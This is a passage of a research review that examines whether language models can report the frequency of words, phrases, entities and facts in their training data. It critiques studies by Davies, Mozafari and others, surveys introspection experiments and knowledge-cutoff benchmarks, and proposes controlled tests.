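The models did well when Davies asked for the most common words in English. GPT-4o's list of 150 left out only about five of COCA's top 100 words, and Gemini's four. The models did worse with the most common words on the web. GPT-4o's list left out 22 of iWeb's top 100, including "I", "he", "go" and "day", but included "website", "click" and "search". Those three words are more common on the web than elsewhere but much less common than "I", so a model asked for the most common words can instead list words that are typical of the source.

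The models did worst when asked to name adjectives near a given rank. The table shows the average true rank of the five words each model gave.

| Requested rank | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 9,000 |
| 20,000 | 9,300 | 8,700 |
| 30,000 | 12,600 | 20,200 |
| 40,000 | 16,400 | 16,500 |
| 50,000 | 12,700 | 23,000 |

Measured by average error in rank, GPT-4o and Gemini did about as badly as chance. GPT-4o missed by 18,800 places and Gemini by 16,100, while picking words at random from a list of 60,000 would give an average error of about 18,300. Always offering a word of rank 30,000 would give an average error of only 12,000.

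However, their errors were mostly in one direction. All 25 of GPT-4o's words and 22 of Gemini's were more common than requested. (Davies writes that a word GPT-4o offered for rank 30,000 was more likely to be near 49,000 than near 11,000, but the data show the opposite.) For rank 50,000, GPT-4o offered "elusive" and "volatile", which are both near rank 8,000, and Gemini offered "ubiquitous". A plausible reason is that people often cite such words as examples of difficult vocabulary but seldom cite truly rare ones.

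Rank also makes some of these errors look bigger than they are. By a rule of thumb called Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. A word at rank 12,700 is then about four times as common as one at rank 50,000, so confusing the two ranks is still a large error.

Davies also asked for the 20 most common words that fit a spelling pattern, such as words containing "break" or ending in "istic". A third to a half of the answers were not among the top 20 in either corpus. Some of Gemini's errors were about spelling rather than frequency. It offered "broken" as a word containing "break" and "fantastic" as one ending in "istic", even after Davies pointed out the mistake.

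None of these tests required models to give an actual count, so the encouraging results for words concern only their order by frequency or their broad frequency level. Sydney Corpus Lab's *Generative AI in corpus linguistics* describes a 2024 study, which concluded that ChatGPT and Copilot could not provide real frequency data because they did not seem to be drawing on any particular corpus.

### Familiarity ratings

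Researchers who study how people process language often ask volunteers to rate how familiar a word is, usually from 1 to 7. Collecting these ratings is expensive, so some researchers now ask models instead. Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024), in *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, published model ratings for more than 400,000 English words and phrases. The ratings were better than the best available frequency counts at predicting how well people recognise words and read them aloud. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* reports that these ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87, about as highly as different sets of human ratings correlate with each other.

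This is the largest body of evidence on models' answers about words, but it concerns familiarity, which is not the same as frequency. The usual instructions define a familiar word as one that people see or hear often and recognise easily. A rare word can still be easy to recognise.

German has many such words because it writes compounds as single words. Hardly anyone writes "Fußballfanatiker" (football fanatic), but German speakers understand it. Compounds also make frequency ambiguous. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (2026), by Conde, Martínez and colleagues, gives the example of "Haus" (house), which occurs 10,265 times in a collection of film and television subtitles. The form "Hause", as in "nach Hause" (homewards), occurs 11,174 times, and "Krankenhaus" (hospital) 2,929 times. Someone who asks how common "Haus" is could mean any combination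 of these.

Conde, Martínez and colleagues collected new human familiarity ratings for 2,010 German words, including many for which frequency disagreed with the ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the model's ratings but only 0.62 with frequency counts. When an earlier study asked German students how often they used or encountered words, their answers correlated more strongly with the counts (0.68) than with the model's familiarity ratings (0.55). The model's ratings therefore match human familiarity more closely than frequency, and are an imperfect substitute for frequency reports.

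Some ratings were far too low by either standard, which shows that a model can rate a common word as unfamiliar. People gave "Hakenkreuz" (swastika) an average of 6.35 out of 7, and the model gave it 1.02. The insult "Hurensohn" occurs about nine times per million words in Conde, Martínez and colleagues' counts, yet the model rated it 1.01. Most of the words with the largest gaps of this kind were taboo, though the harmless "Ecktisch" (corner table) also received 1.06. Training that discourages offensive language probably caused the low ratings for taboo words, but the study didn't test this.

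A word's probability behaves differently from these ratings. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* compared human familiarity ratings for 19,320 English words with the log probabilities GPT-J gave the same words after neutral prompts such as "The following is a word:". Frequency in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, explained 75% of the variation in the log probabilities but only 37% of the variation in the human ratings. People found rare words such as "precancellation" more familiar if they could break them into known parts, but GPT-J did not give such words higher probabilities.

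GPT-J's probabilities followed corpus counts, while GPT-4o-mini's stated ratings followed human familiarity. The two studies used different models and languages, so their results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a model's stated rating of a word isn't just the word's probability converted to a number from 1 to 7.

### How the wording changes the answer

Small changes to the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, tested different prompts on 2,545 English words that already had two sets of human familiarity ratings. The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each other. With the best prompts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with one set and 0.82 with the other.

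A short prompt that didn't define familiarity gave the worst results. The correlation fell by 0.12 when the prompt presented the word in the middle of a sentence without a colon or quotation marks, presumably because it was less clear which word the model should rate.

The largest gains came from using the probabilities of all possible answers instead of only the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the rating 3 a probability of 0.1, the rating 4 a probability of 0.5 and the rating 5 a probability of 0.4. Its stated answer is 4, but the weighted average is

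3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.3.

Another word might also receive a 4, but with most of the remaining probability on 3. Both words would get the same stated answer, but the first would have a higher weighted average, indicating that it was more familiar. Using weighted averages raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation by up to 0.10. For Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, correlations were 0.30 lower without them. The model's output probabilities therefore distinguished between words that received the same stated number.

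Even with this method, Llama's best result was 0.20 below GPT-4o-mini's. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) compared eight models with human ratings of 13 features of words, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini likewise came closest overall. But newer or larger models are not always better at this task. Conde, Grandury and colleagues got worse results from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o.

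They also recommend asking about each word in a separate conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Davies gave the models all 25 adjectives at once, through ordinary chat interfaces. The models had to see all the words together to sort them into equal groups, but repeating the test with the words in a different order would have shown how stable the answers were.

Further training on human ratings raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation to about 0.9. This improvement may not reflect better information about frequency. The model may already have represented the relevant information and learned to use the scale better, or it may have learned what kinds of words people call familiar.

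### Naming phrases and recognising them

Davies had models both produce and rank phrases, sometimes with the same material. In a companion paper on phrases (2025), the models had to name the five most common phrases for each of 30 patterns, such as "dark" plus a noun or "he … his …". In COCA, the most common nouns after "dark" are "side", "hair", "matter", "eyes" and "ages". GPT-4o gave "night", "sky", "room", "shadow" and "cloud".

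The models' lists overlap much less with either corpus than the corpora overlap with each other. The two corpora's top fives have about 3.4 phrases in common on average. GPT-4o's lists had about 1.5 phrases in common with each corpus, and Gemini's about 1.9.

Davies points out that most of the wrong answers sound natural, and that people might well give the same answers if rushed. "Dark night" and "cold ice" are good examples of what the adjectives mean. But people rarely need to mention that ice is cold, which is another case of reporting bias.

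For four of the patterns, Davies then mixed each model's own suggestions with the top five phrases from a corpus and asked the model to rank them all. Doing this with two corpora produced eight lists per model. Davies concludes that the models usually ranked the phrases well and often preferred the corpus phrases to their own. This is true of GPT-4o, which put "dark side", "dark matter" and "dark ages" ahead of "dark night", the highest-ranked of its own suggestions. Across its eight lists of ten, 31 of the 40 phrases in the first five places came from the corpus top fives, compared with about 20 expected from random ordering.

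The conclusion does not hold for Gemini. In seven of its eight lists, Gemini ranked first one of its own suggestions that was not in the corpus top five. Only 24 of the 40 phrases in its top fives came from the corpus lists, and random ordering would give about 22. This chance figure is slightly higher than GPT-4o's because more of Gemini's suggestions were also in the corpus lists. Gemini had done better than GPT-4o at naming phrases, so a model that is better at naming phrases is not necessarily better at ranking them.

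Davies suggests that the models use one process to produce phrases and another to judge them. GPT-4o's results fit this idea, because it ranked phrases it had failed to produce above those it had produced. But the production tasks were also harder, which explains much of the general pattern. Ranking "similar" above "scanty" only requires detecting a 40-fold difference in rank, while naming the top five nouns after "dark" requires finding them among thousands of candidates, some with similar counts. A fair comparison would need ranking and production tasks that are equally hard by some independent measure.

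In *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?*, Davies (2026) repeats that language models are bad at generating frequency data and better at analysing lists they are given. The article supports this with links to the 2025 tests, so it adds no evidence about newer models. The Gemini result is also a reason not to generalise this claim to all language models.

### Words and their genres

In Davies's paper on genres (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini had to say which of six genres each of 60 adjectives was most common in. GPT-4o got 41 right and Gemini got 35, while guessing would get 10 on average. Both recognised all ten academic words, such as "bivariate" and "phonological", but they often confused film dialogue with fiction. The models also had to place 50 phrases with "good", such as "good grace" and "good traction", in one of five categories. GPT-4o got about 41 right and Gemini about 21.

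Some of these tasks depend more on meaning than on frequency. When Davies asked which academic field used a word most, both models were right for 72 of 80 words. But anyone who knows what "dividend" means can assign it to finance without knowing how often it occurs.

The models also produced good examples when the genres were very different. Davies asked two models for adjectives beginning with "s" that are more common in fiction than in academic writing, and for others with the opposite pattern. All 30 of their academic words were correct, as were 27 of their 30 fiction words. They did much worse with verbs that are more common in newspapers than in magazines, where the real differences are small. A model can offer "sociocultural" as an academic word because it associates the word with academic writing, without estimating how common it is.

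In a few cases, the models gave the wrong answer with a confident explanation. Davies asked about "accustomed to" followed by a plain verb, as in "accustomed to have", instead of the standard "accustomed to having". Both models called the plain form an error and said it was very rare. GPT-4o predicted that it would be most common in speech and least common in academic writing.

COCA shows the reverse. The plain form makes up about 5% of cases in speech and 20% in academic writing, with 423 examples in the whole corpus. Some of these are tagging errors, such as "accustomed to respect", where "respect" is a noun. Davies concludes that the predictions probably rest on something other than frequency. The models' explanations suggest that they relied on a rule of grammar, and GPT-4o's explanation also assumed that people break such rules mostly in informal speech.

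Both models made a similar mistake with "started doing" and "started to do", predicting that the "-ing" form would be especially common in fiction because fiction resembles speech. In COCA, its share is about 65% in speech and newspapers but only 53% in fiction, the lowest of any genre. So models can base their frequency reports on general beliefs about language, which can be wrong.

All these tests are about which genre a word belongs to. None of them covers how much of a corpus each genre makes up, which is a different kind of frequency report.

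### Popularity judgments in OLMo models

Mozafari and colleagues compared models' answers with counts from their training data. They indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used for pretraining, midtraining and long-document training of the Olmo 3 family. They then drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They counted every mention of each entity and its aliases, and kept the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

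The researchers tested two instruction-tuned models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in two ways. For direct scores, each model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. For pairwise choices, each model chose which of two entities was more popular and gave a brief explanation. The researchers repeated each comparison three times and used the majority answer.

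The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking. It gives every entity a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A wins is a / (a + b), so with strengths of 3 and 1, A should win 75% of the time. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

The table shows rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types. Wikipedia pageviews are included for comparison.

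| Measure | All entities | Rare entities | Common entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

The larger model's answers matched exposure better on every average, and pairwise choices matched it better than direct scores did. The larger model's pairwise choices had a correlation with exposure of 0.795 across all entities, but only 0.308 among the rare ones and 0.509 among the common ones.

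The correlations also varied by entity type. For the larger model's pairwise choices, the correlation among common entities was 0.696 for locations but 0.389 for works of art. Among rare entities, it was 0.481 for products and only 0.137 for people, so the model could barely rank obscure people by exposure.

The prompts asked about popularity and never mentioned training data or frequency. One told the model to use its "data and general knowledge", and the other described it as having "access to general world knowledge". The study therefore shows how closely popularity judgments match exposure, not how well the models can answer a question about their own corpus. (Whether the match comes from fame is a separate question.)

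### How sampling the extremes raises the correlation

The overall figure is high in large part because of how the researchers chose the entities. For each type, they kept 200 very rare entities and 200 very common ones and left out the 4,600 in between. About half of all possible pairs therefore combine a rare entity with a common one, such as an obscure village with a capital city, and these are easy to tell apart.

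Suppose a model could tell the two groups apart perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random. Spearman's formula uses the squared differences in rank, which for m items in random order add up to m(m² − 1)/6 on average. With two groups of m = 200 and a total of n = 400, the formula gives

ρ = 1 − 2m(m² − 1) / (n(n² − 1)) ≈ 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

A single yes-or-no distinction would therefore produce a correlation of 0.75, about the same as the 0.753 for the larger model's direct scores. Because that model also ordered entities within the groups to some extent, it must have put some entities in the wrong group. Its pairwise choices must have included similar mistakes. If they had separated the groups perfectly, with the same correlations within each group, the overall correlation would have been 0.75 + (0.308 + 0.509)/8 = 0.85 instead of 0.795.

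A random sample of entities would probably have given a lower overall correlation. In an idealised case, where log exposure and the model's judgments both follow bell curves, a linear correlation of 0.5 across all 5,000 entities would rise to about 0.78 if researchers kept only the top and bottom 200. The correlation within each group would be only about 0.2. Mozafari and colleagues measured higher within-group correlations, 0.308 and 0.509, so the correlation across all 5,000 entities could well be higher than 0.5. Calculating it would require data on entities from the middle of the range.

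The figures within groups have the opposite problem. Ranking 200 entities that all have low counts is harder than ranking 200 from the whole range, and small errors in the counts can change the order the model is scored against. The correlation of 0.308 shows that the model had trouble ranking the rarest 4% of entities against one another, but not that it would do equally badly at ranking rare entities against moderately common ones.

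The researchers chose this design to limit the number of prompts. Comparing every pair among all 5,000 entities of each type would have taken about 750 million prompts, while the smaller sample took about 4.8 million. Sampling 400 entities evenly across the range would have taken the same number of prompts and given a better idea of how accurate the judgments are in general.

### Choosing between two names

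Mozafari and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison captures a model's estimate of popularity more faithfully than direct scores. Its advantage may instead come from collecting more data. A direct score is the average of three answers, while an entity's position in the pairwise ranking depends on comparisons with 399 others, each repeated three times. Averaging over more answers reduces noise and breaks ties between entities that would receive the same round number when scored directly.

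Among commonly mentioned people, the correlation between direct scores and exposure fell from 0.480 in the smaller model to 0.126 in the larger one, while the correlation for pairwise comparisons rose from 0.533 to 0.602. The larger model may have given most famous people similarly high direct scores, making them hard to rank. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by probability, as researchers do with familiarity ratings, might recover some of the differences between them.

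When a model correctly picks the more common of two names, its answer doesn't show what the choice was based on. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training corpus of an OLMo 2 model. The logarithm of a country's mentions correlated with the logarithm of its area at 0.62. A model could therefore often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one that appears more often in text. Likewise, a model asked which country is more common in text could do fairly well by naming the larger one. It would be more informative to test pairs for which the two cues disagree, such as a small country that people write about a great deal and a large one that they seldom mention.

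### Facts

There is almost no direct evidence on whether models can report how often a fact appears in text. Studies of facts have instead measured how frequency affects recall. Christoph and colleagues, for example, did not ask their models how common any fact was. Mozafari and colleagues mention claims, events and topics only as subjects for future work.

The results for names may not hold for facts. Paris and Rome are very common names, but the fact that they are twin cities appears much less often than either name. A model that estimated how common a fact is from how common its names are would greatly overestimate it.

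A test could use existing counts to choose pairs of statements in which the rarer statement contains the more common names, then ask a model which statement appears more often in text. It could not count every sentence with both names as an appearance of the fact, because some sentences mention both names without stating the fact. Including them would inflate the count and could lead the test to mark a correct answer wrong.

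## Whether the answers come from the training record or from general knowledge

When a model correctly reports how common something is in its training data, it may be using a trace that training left in it, such as how familiar a name is. Or it may be inferring the answer from general knowledge, as a well-read person would.

A model has privileged access to its training data only when its answer uses a trace that training left in it. The trace need not be a number, and the model need not connect it with training. If a model calls a name common because frequent names are easier for it to process, its answer contains information about its corpus that general knowledge doesn't supply. Many answers could draw on both a trace and general knowledge, so the useful question is whether the trace adds information that a well-read outsider wouldn't have.

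### The argument from popularity judgments

The nearest thing to a case for a trace comes from the Olmo 3 models' judgments of which names are popular. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that pretraining statistics shape these judgments more than popularity in the outside world does. An argument from their results to privileged access needs four claims:

1. The judgments agree with exposure.
2. They agree with exposure more closely than with fame.
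3. Exposure, rather than fame, therefore produces them.
4. A model whose judgments depend on exposure is using a trace of how often it saw each name.

The study supports its claim that the models' judgments agree with exposure well, but not its comparison with fame, because its main table compares every signal with exposure and never compares the models' judgments with Wikipedia pageviews. The table shows only that the larger model's pairwise choices match exposure slightly better than pageviews do (0.795 against 0.755), and that the smaller model's choices match it slightly less well than pageviews do (0.737).

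A fairer comparison would ask how much agreement between judgments and exposure remains among names with equal pageviews. Call the judgments J, exposure E and pageviews W. The correlation with pageviews held fixed is

(r_JE − r_JW × r_WE) / √((1 − r_JW²) × (1 − r_WE²)).

For the larger model's pairwise choices, the correlation with exposure (r_JE) is 0.795, and the correlation between pageviews and exposure (r_WE) is 0.755. The correlation between the choices and pageviews (r_JW) is missing. The partial correlation between choices and exposure, controlling for pageviews, would be 0.49 if r_JW were 0.8 and 0.40 if it were 0.9. No possible value of r_JW brings it below 0.38, and the same calculation for each type of entity gives minimums between 0.29 and 0.43. Pageviews therefore cannot explain all of the larger model's agreement with exposure. For the smaller model, the average figures don't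 rule this out.

However, pageviews are only a rough measure of fame. They count visits to one website between July 2015 and December 2024, and the people readers look up are not always the people writers mention. Suppose a model had no trace of its exposure but could judge fame well. Suppose also that fame correlates at 0.90 with exposure, 0.88 with the model's judgments and 0.84 with pageviews, and that nothing else connects the three. Exposure would then correlate at 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79 with judgments and 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.76 with pageviews, almost exactly the published figures. Even with pageviews held fixed, judgments and exposure would correlate at 0.53. The published pattern could therefore arise just because the larger model's judgments track fame slightly better than pageviews do.

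A separate problem with the last claim is that exposure could produce the judgments through the content of the text instead of the frequency of mentions. A corpus that frequently mentions a politician also contains information about elections, offices and scandals, from which anyone could infer that the politician is well known. Nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so tracing a judgment to pretraining doesn't show that the model used a record of frequency.

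Mozafari and colleagues' best reply to the objection that the model's judgments reflect fame comes from the rare names. For these, the correlation between pageviews and exposure drops to 0.101, but the larger model's pairwise choices still reach 0.308 and do better than pageviews for all five types of entity. If the judgments reflected fame, one might expect them to do poorly on rare names too.

This counts against pageviews as the explanation, but the remaining agreement is small. A correlation of 0.308 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in rank, and general knowledge could plausibly explain that much. Pageviews may be a poor guide here because low visitor numbers are noisy, or because some of these entities have no Wikipedia article. The names also contain clues. A product named after a famous brand probably gets more mentions than one from an unknown maker, and a reader could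 guess the order without having heard of either product.

Mozafari and colleagues tested only Olmo models. A simple control would be to have another developer's model judge the same names and score its judgments against the Olmo counts. If that model also reached about 0.3 on the rare names, that level of agreement would not require anything specific to Olmo's training.

### Testing privileged access with a second model

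The standard test for introspection, the ability to report one's own states or behaviour from the inside, is comparison with a second model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did, and when the researchers modified its behaviour, it predicted the modified behaviour.

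Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect*, studied a kind of self-knowledge that is closer to frequency. They compared models' stated judgments about language with the probabilities that models gave to the same material. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The comparison has to account for similarity, since two models with nearly the same training will resemble each other anyway. Suppose a model's answers agree with its own probabilities on 80% of sentences, with a nearly identical model's on 79%, and with an unrelated model's on 70%. The one-point difference between the first two is about what we would expect without introspection, because every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

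Their result bears on frequency reports because exposure during training affects a model's log probabilities. If models cannot report their own probabilities better than they report a similar model's, they seem less likely to be able to use those probabilities to report frequency. But a model might still use another trace of exposure, such as activations that reflect how familiar a name is.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey interprets the two studies together. In this interpretation, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but neither study shows that a model examines its own processing.

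Later comparisons have had mixed results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four tasks without fine-tuning them. One task asked a model to name a specific word, between the first and the tenth, in the answer it would give to a prompt, without writing any reasoning first. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60%. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, and the comparison did not adjust for similarity between models.

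*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a stricter test with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers trained each model on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers, and on the same kind of claims about the other model. Each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama 3.1 needed less training than Qwen3 to describe features of Llama's activations. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final score, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own, lower, final score. A similar test for frequency could compare how many known counts two models need before they can estimate new ones.

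Self-prediction is an easier test for a model than reporting how often it saw something in training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with a model simulating its own processing. A model can predict the second word of its answer by starting to compute the answer, but it cannot rerun its pretraining to find out how often a name came up. Even strong results on self-prediction would therefore be weak evidence that models can report frequency.

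### Reports about internal states

Other experiments change something inside a model and test whether the model can detect the change. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. While the model processed the first turn of a conversation, they added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread or death, to its activations. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept.

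With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. Signs of detection were strong in the later layers but weakened in the last two or three. A simple question can miss information that a different prompt brings out. But the best prompt varies by model, and the same document lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 75% to 38%.

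The cause is certain to be internal in these experiments, but the model may be detecting something much less specific than the injected concept. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Models that had passed the simpler test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could choose between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, they failed to tell the two apart. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly finds that models can notice an anomaly without reliably identifying its content. A similar sense that a name is unusual might help a model tell a known name from an invented one, but it would be too coarse to rank two known names by frequency.

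Models' reports of their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, show how an accurate answer can come from public clues. Models can sometimes identify their temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the actual setting. The report follows the style of the text, which any reader can see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models estimate their own temperature no better than other models'. That review concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

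Singh and colleagues found another case in which public clues were enough to predict a model's behavior at least as well as the model did. In an earlier study, models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction using only the stored vectors for the names involved. It was right 50% of the time for a Llama model and 57% for a Gemma model, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The researchers suspect that simple properties of the names, such as their frequency, explain this result.

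Singh and colleagues' control would need to be changed for frequency reports. It treats the stored vectors as part of the input, so anything a classifier can read from them counts as available without introspection. But training creates these vectors, and they partly reflect how often each token occurred. An outsider who sees only the text of a name doesn't have them. A frequency report based on the vectors would fail the test but still give information about the corpus that general knowledge doesn't provide.

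The most encouraging precedent is an experiment, described by Singh and colleagues, in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features of the options. The models could then report the weights accurately, and random weights can't be guessed from general knowledge. Those researchers note that such reports may reflect stored knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. This objection matters less for frequency, because a model would need a stored record of training to report it.

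### Asking a model about its own corpus

A model asked what share of its training data was code could answer from published figures for other models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a mix with roughly 17% code, and *Dolma* (2024) lists one with 13.8%. A later model whose training data includes these papers could answer "about 15%" and be roughly right about many models, including itself. For Olmo 3, where code makes up 6.9% of pretraining tokens, the same answer would be about twice the true share.

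Outsiders can estimate a model's training mix from the text it generates, without asking the model about it. For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each of many models, starting from an empty prompt, and used another model to sort the texts by domain. The share of web text in the output correlated with its share in the training data at 0.916. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a similar method that starts from one random token and roughly estimates how much each source contributed to the training data.

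The genres in a model's training data therefore have a measurable effect on its output. A useful test would take models trained on very different mixes and compare the share of code in each model's training data, the share in text it generates freely, and the share it states when asked. If the models all gave a typical published figure, their stated shares would be similar while the other two varied. No such comparison appears to have been published.

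There is no proper test of the question "How many times did you see this text?" either. The closest is a small trial of a yes-or-no version, reported in Source Library's *Did the AI Read This?* (2026), an AI-assisted research note about a digital library of old books. The library asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite whether they had encountered particular books in training. Gemini answered yes for almost every book. When asked for the opening of a rare alchemical treatise from 1621, it produced 680 characters of invented Latin. Haiku usually answered no or "unsure" for obscure books.

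Haiku's answers look sensible, but the library could not check them because it had no access to the training data. To reach a verdict on each book, it combined Haiku's answer with an estimate based on catalogue information, such as whether the book had an English translation. This estimate alone agreed with the final verdict on 88% of books. That figure is inflated because the estimate was part of the verdict, but a good librarian could evidently give similar answers without knowing anything about Haiku's training.

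### Stated and measured knowledge cutoffs

Researchers have more thoroughly tested whether models know when their training data ends. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft questions from news reports, then selected by hand 1,713 questions that a model could not easily have answered before the events they covered. They found the dates at which each model's accuracy dropped and asked the model for its cutoff. The table shows some of the results, using the later date where they found two drops.

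| Model | Model's answer | Measured cutoff | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | December 2023 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | September 2021 | January 2023 | not stated |

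At least ten of the 34 models with a measured cutoff gave a date a year or more too early. Several models from other companies wrongly gave OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-3.5 (September 2021) or GPT-4o (October 2023), or a date close to one of them, probably because their training data contained ChatGPT's answers or text about ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date that was too late. It gave its developer's official cutoff, which was nine months after its measured knowledge had dropped.

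The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that researchers used a search tool for the OLMo corpora to trace a model's false statement about its cutoff to examples in its fine-tuning data. The model had repeated a statement about a cutoff without comparing it with what it had learned.

The true cutoff can be unclear too. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's effective cutoff often differs sharply from the official one and varies between sources within the same corpus. For example, Pęzik and colleagues used news questions and placed Llama 3.3's last drop in September 2023, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's knowledge of American financial data ends in mid-2021.

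Qian and colleagues asked models about individual facts, which brings their study closer to frequency reports. They collected monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions from 1999 to 2026. The models first had to choose the correct value from a list. In a separate prompt, they chose both a value and a statement that they knew it or were guessing. The accuracy scores left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would score about 27%.

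GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the full set. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the correct price, $55.51. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error and kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

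Among facts from the same period, the four leading models were 8 to 39 percentage points more accurate on those they claimed to know. This could be a sign of privileged access, but the comparison mixed different kinds of facts. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices, though it got 59% right. A well-read person would also expect a model to know Federal Reserve decisions more often than closing share prices. Comparing facts of the same kind, and having a second model guess which ones the first would know, would show whether the claims reflect more than general knowledge.

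### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One test is to compare models trained on different corpora. Suppose one name occurs 5,000 times in corpus A and 50 times in corpus B, and another name has the reverse counts. Researchers would ask a model trained on each corpus which name was more common in its own training data. If the models rely on general knowledge, both should tend to choose the same name. If they use a trace of their training data, each should favour the name that is more common in its own corpus. Swapping the order of the names in the question would control for a preference for the first option.

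OLMo 2 and Pythia are the obvious models to compare. Nik Khah compared their loss and found only a faint effect of exposure, but nobody appears to have compared their stated answers. The names in each pair should come from the same genre. Otherwise, a model that had read about the Pile's large collection of medical papers could correctly guess that medical names were common in it. If a weak trace of the training data raised the share of correct choices from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 780 independent pairs of names for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

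**Researchers can plant invented names in the training data at known counts.** A model can't infer from general knowledge how often an invented name appeared if the name gives no hint and the counts are assigned at random. Several studies have built most of this experiment for other purposes. For *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers created 50 pairs of fictional people and trained models on sentences that linked each person to two possible answers at different rates. At the strongest setting, a person described in 100 sentences would be linked to one answer 70 times and to the other 5 times, with the pattern reversed for the other person in the pair. The ratio changed which answer the models preferred, but the researchers did not ask the models how often either answer had appeared.

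*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) studies how easily models can forget facts, using models trained on invented biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) also controls how often invented biographical facts appear, but measures false statements and confidence. The *Hubble* models were trained on data with texts inserted up to 256 times. All of these models could be used to test whether models can report frequency, but researchers would still need to ask them which of two planted items was more common.

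A model might judge a name's frequency by how much it can recall about the person, just as people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This would still be privileged access, since an outsider doesn't share the model's memory, but the judgment would reflect the amount of information about the person as well as how often the name was repeated. Researchers could separate the two by including 64 different facts about one invented person in the training data, each stated once, and a single fact about another, stated 64 times. A model that reports how often each name appeared should rate the two as equally common.

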